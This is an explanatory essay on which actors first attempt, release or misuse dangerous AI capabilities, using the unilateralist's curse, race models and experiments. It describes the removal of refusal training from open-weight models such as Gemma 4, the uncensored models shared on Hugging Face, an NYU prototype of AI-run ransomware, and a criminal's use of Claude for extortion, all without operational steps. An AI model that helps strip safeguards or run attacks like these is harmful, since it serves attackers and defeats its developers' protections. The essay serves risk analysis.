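# Selection Effects on Who First Attempts Dangerous AI Capabilities

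## What does it mean to attempt a dangerous capability first?

Google released the AI model Gemma 4 in April 2026. Within 90 minutes, by his own account, the programmer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann had removed the training that makes it refuse harmful requests (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times, 2026). The summer before, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues at New York University reported in *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) that they had built, as a demonstration, ransomware (software that locks or steals a victim's files for money) that an AI model ran from start to finish.

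A dangerous capability is something a model can do, or that people can make it do, that could cause serious harm, such as writing working attacks on software. Whenever a developer releases a model with such a capability, or announces one but withholds it, someone becomes the first to bypass its protections, build an equivalent or use it in an attack. If careful people are usually first, they can warn others while there is still time to prepare, but if reckless or hostile people are, others may not learn of the danger until the harm is done.

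### Models, safeguards and the ways past them

A chatbot runs on a model, a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. The developer sets these numbers through training, and they determine how the model turns a request into an answer. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Google's Gemma 4, announced on April 2, 2026, is open-weight, and its licence allows commercial use (Seroter, *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud*, 2026). Closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stay on their developers' machines, and outsiders can use them only through the developers' own services.

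Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, mostly keep their best models closed, but open-weight models are not far behind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the lag at "only several months", while the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, puts it at about a year. Developers also cannot take back weights once they have published them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats openness as a spectrum on which release becomes irreversible once outsiders can hold the weights themselves, and it concludes that this makes whatever a developer does before that point more important.

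Developers safeguard their models by training them to refuse harmful requests and by adding filters that check inputs and outputs. The training is built into the model's weights, but the filters are separate programs that usually run on the developer's servers, so a person who runs a downloaded copy at home typically runs it without the filters. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* explains that open-weight models run on users' own computers, without needing the internet, and that their makers cannot monitor the questions users ask.

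A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request that its safeguards should block. It does not change the model, so the next user faces the same safeguards. Safeguard removal is a lasting change to an open-weight model's parameters that stops it refusing, and every copy of the altered model carries the change. Outsiders cannot easily do this to a closed model, because they do not have its weights. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has published after safeguard removal. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 originals on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

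Neither technique teaches a model anything new. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes two tests by the frontier developer Anthropic that show the difference between capability and compliance. In the first, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, which is a measure of its capability. In the second, a version without its safeguards complied with every harmful request. This shows how little kept the model from complying once the safeguards were removed, and a much weaker model could have scored the same.

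Reproduction is the remaining route when outsiders can neither download the model nor query it. If a developer withholds a model it judges too dangerous to release, another group may then train or assemble a system with the same capability. The lag between closed and open-weight models is only a rough guide to how long that takes, because the one-year estimate comes from an index that combines 39 benchmarks. A rival might match a single dangerous skill well before or well after it matches the average.

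In practice, the boundaries between these categories are unclear. Raz and colleagues wrote that they used no jailbreak. They worded their requests to look legitimate, and the open-weight models they used mostly complied. Whether that counts as a jailbreak depends on whether the safeguards should have caught the requests, so two people compiling a list of first jailbreaks could reasonably disagree about including it.

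### Three kinds of first

"Who was first?" can refer to three separate events. The first attempt happens when someone does the thing at all, in public or private. The first release happens when someone makes the result available to others. The first harmful use happens when someone harms people with it.

The New York team made an attempt but not a deliberate release, since they say they put out no usable samples. There was no harmful use either, and the OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) noted that the prototype had caused no actual harm, but treated it as a sign of what might come. According to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, Anthropic disclosed in the same month that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, which was harmful use without a release.

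Which of the two came first also depends on how narrowly the capability is defined. Raz and colleagues claimed to be first with ransomware that plans and carries out a whole attack with no human involved, though they acknowledged an earlier prototype that used a model to write spying software on the fly. The criminal may well have been ahead of them on extortion in which an AI model does much of the work. A claim about who goes first therefore needs a definition of the capability that is fixed before anyone looks at who attempted it.

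Weidmann's case can be divided in a similar way. His 90 minutes cover the time from Google's release of Gemma 4 to the removal of its safeguards. Uploading a copy for others to download comes later, and someone else often makes that copy convenient to run. 10a Labs found that only 24% of the people who produce uncensored models also repackage such models for ordinary computers. The first harmful use of the modified model, if there has been one, probably took place unobserved on a private machine.

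Attempting a dangerous capability, releasing it and using it to cause harm favour different people because they have different requirements and rewards. An attempt requires ability and access, and can be made in private. A release also requires a willingness to let strangers have the result, and it rewards people who want credit or influence. Harmful use requires a victim and someone who either wants to hurt that victim or fails to consider the harm. The user has every reason to keep quiet, and may need no technical skill if others have already built the capability. A careful laboratory can therefore be the first to attempt a capability without ever releasing it or using it harmfully. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, drew a related distinction when he told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but that this differs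 from distributing the model on a mass scale.

### What caution consists of

The idea that the least cautious people go first requires a definition of caution. The word can refer to at least three things: how much risk a person sees in an act, how much weight they give to harm to others, and how carefully they act and share what they have made. The same person can be high on one of these and low on another.

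Weidmann sees little added risk. He told NPR that an AI model is a tool for processing and retrieving information, like a search engine, and that because it is a tool, some people will use it for crime. He is also concerned about harm to others, arguing that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, the result "will lock in power structures forever". Someone who thinks he is mistaken may still call him incautious, but the disagreement is largely about how dangerous the models are and which danger is worse.

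The New York team, by contrast, shows that people who see a great deal of risk, and care about it, can still be careless with what they make. Md Raz, the lead author, told CyberScoop that the group started the project because they thought ransomware was getting worse as AI improved, and that they withheld scripts and other material for fear that attackers would use it. They ran their experiments in isolation, but during final testing they uploaded the program to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files and where security companies look for new ones. The security company ESET (2025) found it there, knew nothing about its origin except that the uploader was in the United States, and announced the discovery of the first AI-powered ransomware. The upload did little harm because the program does not work outside a laboratory, according to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first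 AI-powered ransomware*. If it had, the upload would have come close to an accidental release.

A careless person underrates the danger or handles the work badly, and would be sorry if someone got hurt, while a malicious person wants the harm or what it brings, such as a ransom. Malicious people may estimate the risk to others accurately and work very carefully, mostly to avoid getting caught. The two also come to light in different ways. Someone who thinks a stripped model is harmless has no reason to hide it and may advertise it, whereas the criminal in Anthropic's report was discovered because the company whose model he was using investigated him. Better information might change a careless person's mind, but it wouldn't change a malicious person's aims and could even help achieve them.

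Some people have legitimate reasons to work with uncensored models. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that such models are useful for catching bad actors and for cybersecurity research, and Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, suggested that police might use them to simulate attacks. Treating the removal of a model's safeguards as proof of low caution would be unfair to such people. It would also make the claim that incautious people go first true by definition, so no observation could count against it. Testing the claim requires a sign of caution that is independent of the attempt, such as what a person had said about the risks beforehand, or whether they warned anyone and held material back.

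### The hypothesis and its rivals

A selection effect is a difference between the people who do something and the people who could have done it, that arises from how people come to be in the first group. For example, the people already swimming in a cold lake early on the first warm Sunday of April mind cold water less than the average visitor does. This is because those who mind it more are still on the bank, not because swimming there has toughened the others.

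The proposed selection effect is that the least cautious actors will be the first to attempt dangerous capabilities. The best-known argument for this is the unilateralist's curse, the idea that when any one of many actors can take a step alone, the step will be taken too often, and by whoever judges it most favourably.

The weak form of the hypothesis is that incautious actors are over-represented among first movers, meaning that their share of first movers is larger than their share of everyone able to act. The strong form is that most first movers are incautious.

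Suppose that 1,000 people are able to remove the safeguards from new open-weight models, and that 100 of them are incautious. Over 20 releases, an incautious person comes first six times. Incautious people make up 10% of those able to act and 30% of first movers, so they are over-represented by a factor of 3. The weak form holds in this example, but the strong form fails because cautious people come first the other 14 times. A group this small would have to be over-represented by a factor of more than 5 to supply most of the first movers.

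The strong form can also hold without the weak one. If 600 of the 1,000 were incautious and they came first in 11 releases out of 20, they would be a majority of first movers (55%) but would come first slightly less often than their 60% share would predict. We can therefore learn little from a count of reckless first movers without an estimate of how many reckless people could have acted. That number also changes as the work gets easier, because more people can do it and nobody has measured how cautious they are. Schwartz told NPR that stripping a model's safeguards used to take a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, but that a laptop costing about $400 is now enough.

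Both forms of the hypothesis need a separate test for each kind of first. The weak form is nearly a truism for harmful use, since people who care a lot about others seldom attack them, and the main exceptions are accidents. The hypothesis could more plausibly be wrong about the first attempt and the first release.

It has four rivals, and the lake has a version of each:

- Ability and access: the early swimmers may be the ones who swim best or live nearest, whatever they feel about the cold.
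- Sheer numbers: if nearly all the visitors are cautious, the first one in may well be cautious too.
- Reward for publishing: a prize for the first swim would draw in people who would otherwise have waited, as credit for a new result draws in researchers.
- A partial record: a passer-by can name only the swimmers she saw. Weidmann's 90 minutes are public because he told a newspaper, and the New York prototype surfaced when ESET came across a file; anyone who did the same things earlier and kept quiet is missing from both stories.

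## Why would the least cautious be expected to go first?

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier in Australia, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. He needed nobody's agreement, so he could have imported them even if every other landowner had thought it was a bad idea.

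Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas use Austin's rabbits to illustrate the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), which they later revised as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Their argument is about people who mean well, however, so applying it to caution takes an extra step.

### The model and its numbers

The model has N actors, each able to take the same step. The step's true value for the common good, V*, is the same whoever takes it, and is negative if the step does more harm than good. Nobody knows V*, so each actor relies on an estimate, equal to V* plus a random error d, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and have the same distribution F, where F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x.

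Suppose the step is harmful, so that V* is negative. An actor takes it by mistake if V* + d is above zero, which means that d must be larger than −V*. The probability of that is 1 − F(−V*), so the actor holds back with probability F(−V*). Because the errors are independent, we can multiply these probabilities together, and the chance that all N actors hold back is F(−V*)^N. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is therefore:

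P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Bostrom and colleagues consider a case where V* is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a typical error is about as large as the harm. An actor's error is at most 1 with probability 0.841, so a lone actor goes ahead by mistake with probability 0.16. With four actors, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.841^4, or about 0.50. The same formula gives the other figures below, including those for a step that does twice as much harm.

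| Actors able to take the step | Chance that someone takes it if V* = −1 | Chance that someone takes it if V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| 100 | above 0.99 | 0.90 |

Someone in a group of a hundred will probably take the more harmful step, though probably no one in a group of five would. Falling costs matter because when anyone with a cheap laptop can strip a model's safeguards, more people are able to take the step (N). The chance that at least one of them does so by mistake (P) then grows, even if nobody's judgement has got worse. The working paper includes a short proof that P approaches 1 as N increases, unless errors have an upper limit and the step is so harmful that no possible error could make it look good.

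Having more actors makes a good step less likely to be missed. If V* is +1, a lone actor wrongly holds back with probability 0.16, but five actors all hold back only about once in 10,000. The problem is reversed when any one person can block something, and Bostrom and colleagues give the vetoes of the United Nations Security Council as an example.

The numbers depend heavily on the errors being independent. If all twenty actors had read the same misleadingly reassuring safety tests and made the same error, they would act or hold back together, and the chance of a mistake would stay at 0.16. Real groups fall between full independence and identical errors. The 5,000 people who download a model may hold only a few dozen separately formed opinions about its dangers, and those few dozen are closer to the right N for the formula.

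### Who takes the step

Bostrom and colleagues compare the unilateralist's curse with the winner's curse, a problem in auctions. Suppose several companies bid for the drilling rights to an oil field that would be worth the same to any of them, and each makes its own estimate of how much oil there is. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest is probably too high, and the company that made it wins and overpays. The unilateralist's curse has the same structure, except that the unilateralist is trying to do good rather than make a profit.

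In the example with V* = −1, the average estimate is −1 however many actors there are, so the group judges the step correctly on average. But the highest of five estimates averages about +0.2, and the highest of twenty about +0.9. The person who acts is the one who happens to overestimate the step's value the most, even though nobody in the model is selfish, reckless or biased.

This person is incautious only in the sense of seeing less risk than the others do, and may see more risk than they do the next time. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, for example, went from holding back to acting because his estimate of the risks changed, without becoming a less careful man. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off an enormously powerful chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working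 on a bomb and told colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

The model also explains who first releases dangerous knowledge better than who first attempts a dangerous capability. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments, all with large weapons programmes, knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. The model explains this release well, since one publisher was enough and the effects fell on everyone. It explains much less about first attempts, which an actor can make in private with little effect on anyone else, or about harmful use by people who intend the harm.

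### Adding differences in caution

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, every actor uses the same threshold and acts if its estimate is above zero. Suppose instead that eighteen of twenty actors want a margin of safety and act only on an estimate above 1, while the other two are incautious and act on any estimate above 0. If V* is −1, an incautious actor needs an error larger than 1 to go ahead, which has a probability of 0.159. A cautious actor needs an error larger than 2, which has a probability of 0.023, so each incautious actor is about seven times as likely to act as each cautious one.

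On average, 0.32 incautious actors and 0.41 cautious ones will go ahead. The incautious are 10% of the group but about 44% of those who act, and if chance decides who gets there first, they will be roughly the same share of first movers. They are over-represented by a factor of more than 4, so the weak form of the hypothesis holds. The strong form, that most first movers are incautious, narrowly fails. It succeeds if the step is more harmful:

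| True value of the step | Chance that an incautious actor acts | Chance that a cautious actor acts | Incautious share of those who act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 26% |
| −1 | 0.16 | 0.023 | 44% |
| −2 | 0.023 | 0.0013 | 65% |

The more harmful the step, the more the people who take it differ from the people who could have. This pattern comes partly from assuming that errors follow a normal distribution, in which very large errors are extremely rare. If people sometimes make wild misjudgements, the gap may level off or even shrink as the harm grows. The least cautious would still be expected to go first without that assumption, because any error large enough to make a cautious actor take the step would also be large enough to make an incautious one take it.

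The first mover is now selected for both low caution and a large error, and more of one can make up for less of the other. Among those who act when V* is −1, the cautious have misjudged the step by 2.4 on average and the incautious by 1.5. So when a cautious person does go first, it is probably because they have made a serious mistake.

A low threshold can represent either of two kinds of incaution. Someone who gives little weight to harm to others will act on a weaker case. Someone who always underrates the danger by 1 behaves exactly like a person with an accurate view and a threshold lower by 1. The model does not include the third part of caution, how carefully people handle and share what they make, because the step has the same value whoever takes it.

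Lasting differences in caution would lead the same people, or the same kind of people, to act first in release after release, whereas error alone would make the first movers change at random. Differences in skill would also produce repeat first movers, so seeing the same names again would not be enough to show that caution was the cause.

Selection may also start before anyone is able to act. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people can't undertake a risky project only because they thought it was a bad idea and stopped developing the ability. If so, the people able to strip a model's safeguards already include a smaller share of worried people than the public does. Comparing first movers with everyone able to act would then understate how much caution matters, because some cautious people would already be missing from the comparison group.

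### Remedies and their weak point

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" as a remedy. Under this principle, people who are acting for the common good, and know that others could take the same step, should make themselves less likely to act, by enough to cancel out the group's bias toward acting. Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways to do this.

The simplest remedy is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning. If five actors separately estimate the value of a step whose true value is −1, there is a 58% chance that at least one estimate is above zero, compared with about a 1% chance that their average is. But the actors may not know who the others are, talking may not settle the disagreement, and sometimes the information is itself dangerous.

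Actors who can't talk to each other can set a higher threshold for acting. Each asks what the step would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably, because only then does its own decision make a difference. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold for an example in which the true values and the errors in the estimates are both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should act on any estimate above 0, but two actors should each require 0.54, and four should each require 1.

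With four actors and a step worth −1, a threshold of 1 cuts the chance of a mistake from 0.50 to 0.09. It also lowers the chance that a step worth +1 goes ahead, from almost certain to 0.94. But the actors must have some idea of how many others there are, and the authors doubt that people can usually do this kind of calculation.

The third way is to defer to a group or an institution while keeping one's own opinion. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest of five people decide, would reduce the chance of a mistake from 0.58 to 0.16. A majority vote would reduce it to 0.03. Bostrom and colleagues give an example from 1974, when a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which led to safety guidelines.

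Voluntary restraint works best when everyone takes part. Suppose that three of the four actors adopt the threshold of 1 and the fourth still acts on any estimate above 0. The chance of a mistake is then 0.21, still much lower than 0.50. But the holdout, a quarter of the group, now accounts for about 70% of the expected mistakes. Voluntary restraint can therefore make harmful steps rarer while increasing the share of them taken by the least cautious.

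### Would sensible people already hold back?

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts the formula but objects that it applies only to irrational actors, who don't consider what others' inaction implies. The post adapts a result about juries that must reach a unanimous verdict, from Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998).

The post describes scientists deciding whether to publish a discovery that is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. Each has a private impression, which is right with some fixed probability, and one publication is enough to make the discovery public. Suppose there are five scientists whose impressions are right 75% of the time, and one has a favourable impression. Her decision matters only if the other four stay silent. If they are following their own impressions, their silence means that all four have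 unfavourable ones. With one impression for and four against, the chance that publishing would be beneficial is 1 in 28, so she should stay silent too.

But if everyone reasons this way, everyone will stay silent whatever their impression. A scientist then learns nothing from the others' silence and may as well trust her own judgement. The solution is for each scientist with a favourable impression to publish only some of the time. By the post's calculation, if there are fifteen scientists, each should do so with a probability of about 15%. In a footnote to the 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues had described a similar strategy, in which each actor sees a green light that is right 75% of the time and responds to it only sometimes.

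Under the post's formulas, fifteen scientists who each follow their own impressions have a 99% chance of publishing a harmful discovery. If they randomise in the rational way, the chance is still 43%, and they fail to publish a beneficial discovery 18% of the time. If they took a majority vote instead, they would make a mistake less than 2% of the time. The post calls rational unilateralists "still rather lousy" and recommends that they collaborate.

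There is also a good deal of evidence that people don't reason this way. *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014) reports a voting experiment in which subjects needed to work out what other votes would imply if their own vote were decisive. Between 50% and 80% of them behaved non-optimally, depending on the feedback they received, and experience and hints did not remove the mistakes. The subjects could learn from actual events but had trouble learning from hypothetical ones.

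An experiment in Louis (2025), *Failures of Contingent Thinking and the Winner's Curse*, is closer to the unilateralist's position. Two players are offered a barrel of apples that may contain some bad ones, and each privately inspects one apple. The second player can get the barrel only if the first player, a computer, turns it down, which it does only after finding a bad apple. The second player should therefore always refuse. About a third of the subjects did better when they could see the first player's decision than when they had to imagine it. The rest split evenly between those who reasoned well in both versions and those who relied only on their own apple in both. So about two in three subjects fell for the winner's curse when they could not see the first player's decision.

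Experience helps some bidders avoid the winner's curse. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a study of federal auctions in which companies' bids were impressively rational. But Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, describe laboratory experiments in which the curse persisted despite high stakes and moderate experience, and faded only among extremely experienced bidders. In one experiment, construction managers who bid for contracts professionally did no better than students. The researchers who ran it concluded that the curse is likely to be strongest in new markets and those with high turnover of participants.

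Work on newly released AI models resembles such a market. Each model brings new capabilities, and many of the people who modify it may never have faced a similar decision. A frontier developer that decides several times a year whether to release something has more chance to learn. If only some people make the correction, the first critic's argument describes another kind of selection, in which those who have asked themselves why nobody else has acted tend to drop out.

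### Is unilateral action usually good, or already under control?

*The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good* (Hornbein 2020) objects instead that people use the idea of the curse to stop others from doing things, when much of what we now regard as progress came from individuals who acted against the opinion of their time. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery. Conformity, loyalty and punishment already discourage dissent, so Hornbein thinks a general principle of conformity would only discourage it further.

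Bostrom and colleagues had partly conceded this. In the working paper, they called it embarrassing that their principle seemed to require Galileo to obey the Church. They replied that we may remember unilateralists' successes better than their failures, and suggested that the curse may have done good by offsetting an excessive respect for authority. If so, removing the curse might have made things worse in the past. But the curse could still be harmful where that respect has weakened, as it may have in modern science, which rewards people for being first.

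The historical balance has little bearing on who goes first. When five actors estimate the value of a step worth +1, the highest estimate averages about 2.2. The most enthusiastic actor still goes first and still overrates the step, but is right that it is worth taking. Hornbein's argument is a reason to doubt that restraint is always wise, but it does not change the selection effect.

Another of his points does count against the hypothesis. In areas such as weapons technology, he says, people widely understand the dangers, and well-meaning individuals are "at most a minor factor" in unilateral action. If he is right, the first harmful use will usually come from someone who wants the harm or hopes to gain from it, and a theory about honest misjudgement will explain little of it. The removal of safeguards from open-weight models is different because people such as Philipp Emanuel Weidmann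 argue openly that it does more good than harm.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument as true but asks how often it matters in practice. One of the original examples was a country that decides alone to cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Armstrong thinks international negotiation would probably prevent this, as it has restrained pollution, because long talks lead the parties to share what they know. Institutions can also make use of individual errors. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such problems.

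Armstrong lists three situations in which this protection is weak: small risks of enormous harm, areas with poor regulation, and new technologies. He gives future AI, though not the AI of 2016, as an example of all three together. Open-weight models pose a further difficulty because anyone can act on downloaded weights immediately, whereas a drug goes through safety checks between its discovery and its sale.

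Biotechnology raises a similar worry. In 2016, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), a team led by the virologist David Evans at the University of Alberta made horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, in the laboratory. The team wanted to show that this was possible and, in the longer term, to help develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse, with one scientist out of a hundred pursuing research that ought to be left alone. The answer depends on whether the work did more harm than good, and on whether other scientists who could have done it had held back because they thought it too dangerous. Laws can't always prevent such cases, because countries may also disagree. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the country that judges a step most favourably is the most likely to allow it.

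### What the model leaves out

The model gives the probability that somebody will act, but not when, so it includes a set of willing actors but no first mover. If eight of twenty actors are willing, something outside the model must determine which of them acts first. The 44% in the example above was based on the assumption that this was chance.

The N-actor model also leaves out differences in skill. It assumes that all N actors can take the step equally easily, and it excludes anyone who can't take it. In reality, one person may be able to strip an AI model's safeguards in an hour while another needs a month of trial and error, and the first could easily finish sooner despite being much less eager.

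Actors also differ in their access to a capability, though the simple argument that the least cautious go first assumes they don't. A developer may invite outside researchers to test a model weeks before release, who can then attempt things that the public can't yet try. Reproducing a withheld model, as outsiders did with OpenAI's GPT-2, takes computing power as well as thinking it is a good idea. A reckless person with no computers or expertise may be the most willing to try a capability and still be the last to do so.

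## When do ability, numbers or reward decide who goes first?

Modelling the first attempt as a race is a simple way to add time, skill and access to the argument. Suppose each person able to attempt a capability has a constant chance of doing so in any given week, whatever everyone else does. This chance, the person's attempt rate, depends on willingness, skill, time and access, so an eager beginner and a reluctant expert may have the same rate.

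If group g has n_g members who each attempt at rate r_g, the group makes n_g × r_g attempts a week on average. The probability that the first attempt comes from that group is its share of the total across all groups:

P(g is first) = n_g r_g / (n_1 r_1 + n_2 r_2 + …)

### A worked example

Suppose that 1,000 careful researchers and 50 careless actors could all attempt the same capability. Each researcher has an attempt rate of 0.002 a week, and so would take 500 weeks on average to make an attempt. Each careless actor has a rate of 0.02 a week and would take 50 weeks on average. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real ones.

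Together the researchers make 1,000 × 0.002 = 2 attempts a week, and the careless actors make 50 × 0.02 = 1. The probability that a careless actor makes the first attempt is therefore 1/(2 + 1), or one third. With three attempts a week, the average wait for the first is a little over two days, even though each individual rarely makes an attempt.

Careless actors are 4.8% of the population but make 33% of first attempts, 7 times their share. They are still a minority of first movers, so only the weak form of the hypothesis holds. Researchers outnumber them by 20 to 1, so careless actors would have to act more than 20 times as quickly as researchers to make most first attempts, and they act only 10 times as quickly.

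The two measures can move in opposite directions. If the number of researchers doubled to 2,000, the careless share of first attempts would fall to 20%, but the careless would be only 2.4% of the population, so their over-representation would rise from 7 to about 8.

Now suppose researchers release 10% of their successes and careless actors release 90% of theirs. Researchers then make 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 releases a week and careless actors make 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, so careless actors account for 0.9/1.1, or about 82%, of releases.

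| | Researchers | Careless actors | Careless share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to act | 1,000 | 50 | 4.8% |
| Attempts per week | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| Releases per week | 0.2 | 0.9 | 82% |

With the same people and the same attempt rates, only the weak form of the hypothesis holds for first attempts, but both forms hold for first releases. This is because caution affects both the decision to attempt and the decision to share. In about half of all such races, a researcher would make the first attempt and a careless actor would make the first release. Anyone who learned of the capability only from the release would wrongly conclude that a careless actor had made the first attempt.

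### Skill and head starts

A constant attempt rate favors beginners, because it gives them some chance of succeeding within the first hour. But they may need a week to learn the method, or may have to wait a week for access that researchers already have. Suppose that the careless actors in the example can achieve nothing in the first week. They then have their one-in-three chance of going first only if no researcher makes an attempt in that week, which has a probability of e^−2, or about 14%. Their share of first attempts falls from 33% to 4.5%, slightly below their share of the population, so a one-week delay is enough to make even the weak form fail.

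A head start in skill or access can decide who attempts a capability first, but it has much less effect on who releases it first. The researchers release so rarely that there is an 82% chance of no release in the first week, and the careless still make about 67% of first releases.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, in which a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. Chance sets each team's capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins, and its project then ends in disaster with a probability of 1 minus its safety level.

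When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take fewer precautions to compensate. They still lose, because in equilibrium the most capable team always wins. The danger depends on μ, which sets how widely the teams' skill can vary. For two teams that each consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, the paper's formula gives a 67% chance of disaster if μ is 1, but only 8% if μ is 4. The risk falls because skimping on safety gains a team little when differences in skill are large.

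All the teams in this model have the same attitudes, so it can't directly show whether a reckless team would beat a more skilful one, but the scoring rule gives some indication. Abandoning every precaution improves a team's score by at most 1. If μ is 4, one of two teams leads in skill by more than that in about 56% of races, so it can take every precaution and still beat a rival that takes none. This can never happen if μ is 1. The less cautious are therefore more likely to come first in work that many people can do about equally well than in work that requires rare skill.

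### Who can afford to go first

Some capabilities appear first in models that cost many millions of dollars to train. While training costs that much, almost everyone has an attempt rate of zero, however careless they are. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how this changes as better chips and algorithms make training cheaper. For example, training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

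Falling costs have two effects. A fixed amount of money buys a more capable model (the performance effect), which keeps the largest spenders ahead and lets them reach new capabilities first. Any given capability also becomes cheaper (the access effect), so more people can reach it. In an example from Pilz and his co-authors, large developers are the first to reach an imaginary "Capability X", followed by companies with smaller budgets, and finally by individuals and academic groups. By the time the smaller companies have it, the large developers may already have something more dangerous.

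The image classifier became 200 times cheaper in four years. If a capability that cost $100 million to train followed the same path, it would cost $500,000 after four years and $2,500 after eight. A handful of developers could attempt it at the start, many companies after four years, and a very large number of individuals after eight. Those individuals would include far more careless people than the original handful, but they would be too late to make the first attempt. They might still be the first to release the capability or use it harmfully. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time before others catch up a "critical period", when developers and governments can prepare defences.

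The argument rests on three simplifying assumptions: each group's spending stays constant, everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and people can use only the models they train themselves. But large developers have increased their spending faster than others, which lengthens their lead. The assumption that people use only their own models fails completely when a developer publishes a model's weights. Everyone who can run the model then gets access on the same day, without paying for the training.

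The computing power needed to run a capable model is falling too. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, analysed test results for more than 5,000 open-weight models and found that the size needed to reach a given score had fallen about tenfold in a year. He also simulated the computing needs of disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns, and estimated that consumer hardware could handle nearly all of them. He acknowledges that high test scores don't guarantee usefulness, and that nobody has fully proved that models this small could carry out the campaigns. But hardware is unlikely to stop many careless people once a capable model of this size is available to download.

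The largest spenders usually go first, but not always. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computing power of GPT-3, a language model from the same year. Similar tools could help someone without a large budget design a biological weapon. A developer may also train a model without noticing that it has a dangerous capability. The developer is then the first to have the capability, but an outsider may be the first to attempt it.

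Where only developers with large budgets can go first, the one that does may be careful or reckless. Developers' caution may also depend on how close their rivals are.

### Is caution a fixed trait?

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, said he would also prefer this but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites these remarks as evidence that each company would like to slow down if its rivals did. If so, no single level of caution would predict what either company does in every situation.

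Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied this question in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* with 338 people recruited online. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, and tied players shared it.

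Players who made unsafe choices put their own earnings at risk. If they won or tied, they could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the proportion of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Even in the most dangerous version, one unsafe move in a nine-round race added only a 10% risk and was enough to beat a rival who always played safe.

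Before the race, participants took a standard test of risk attitudes in which they chose between gambles. The researchers had predicted that the results would help explain who played unsafely, but the relationship was not statistically significant. Contrary to their other main prediction, people played unsafely about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%.

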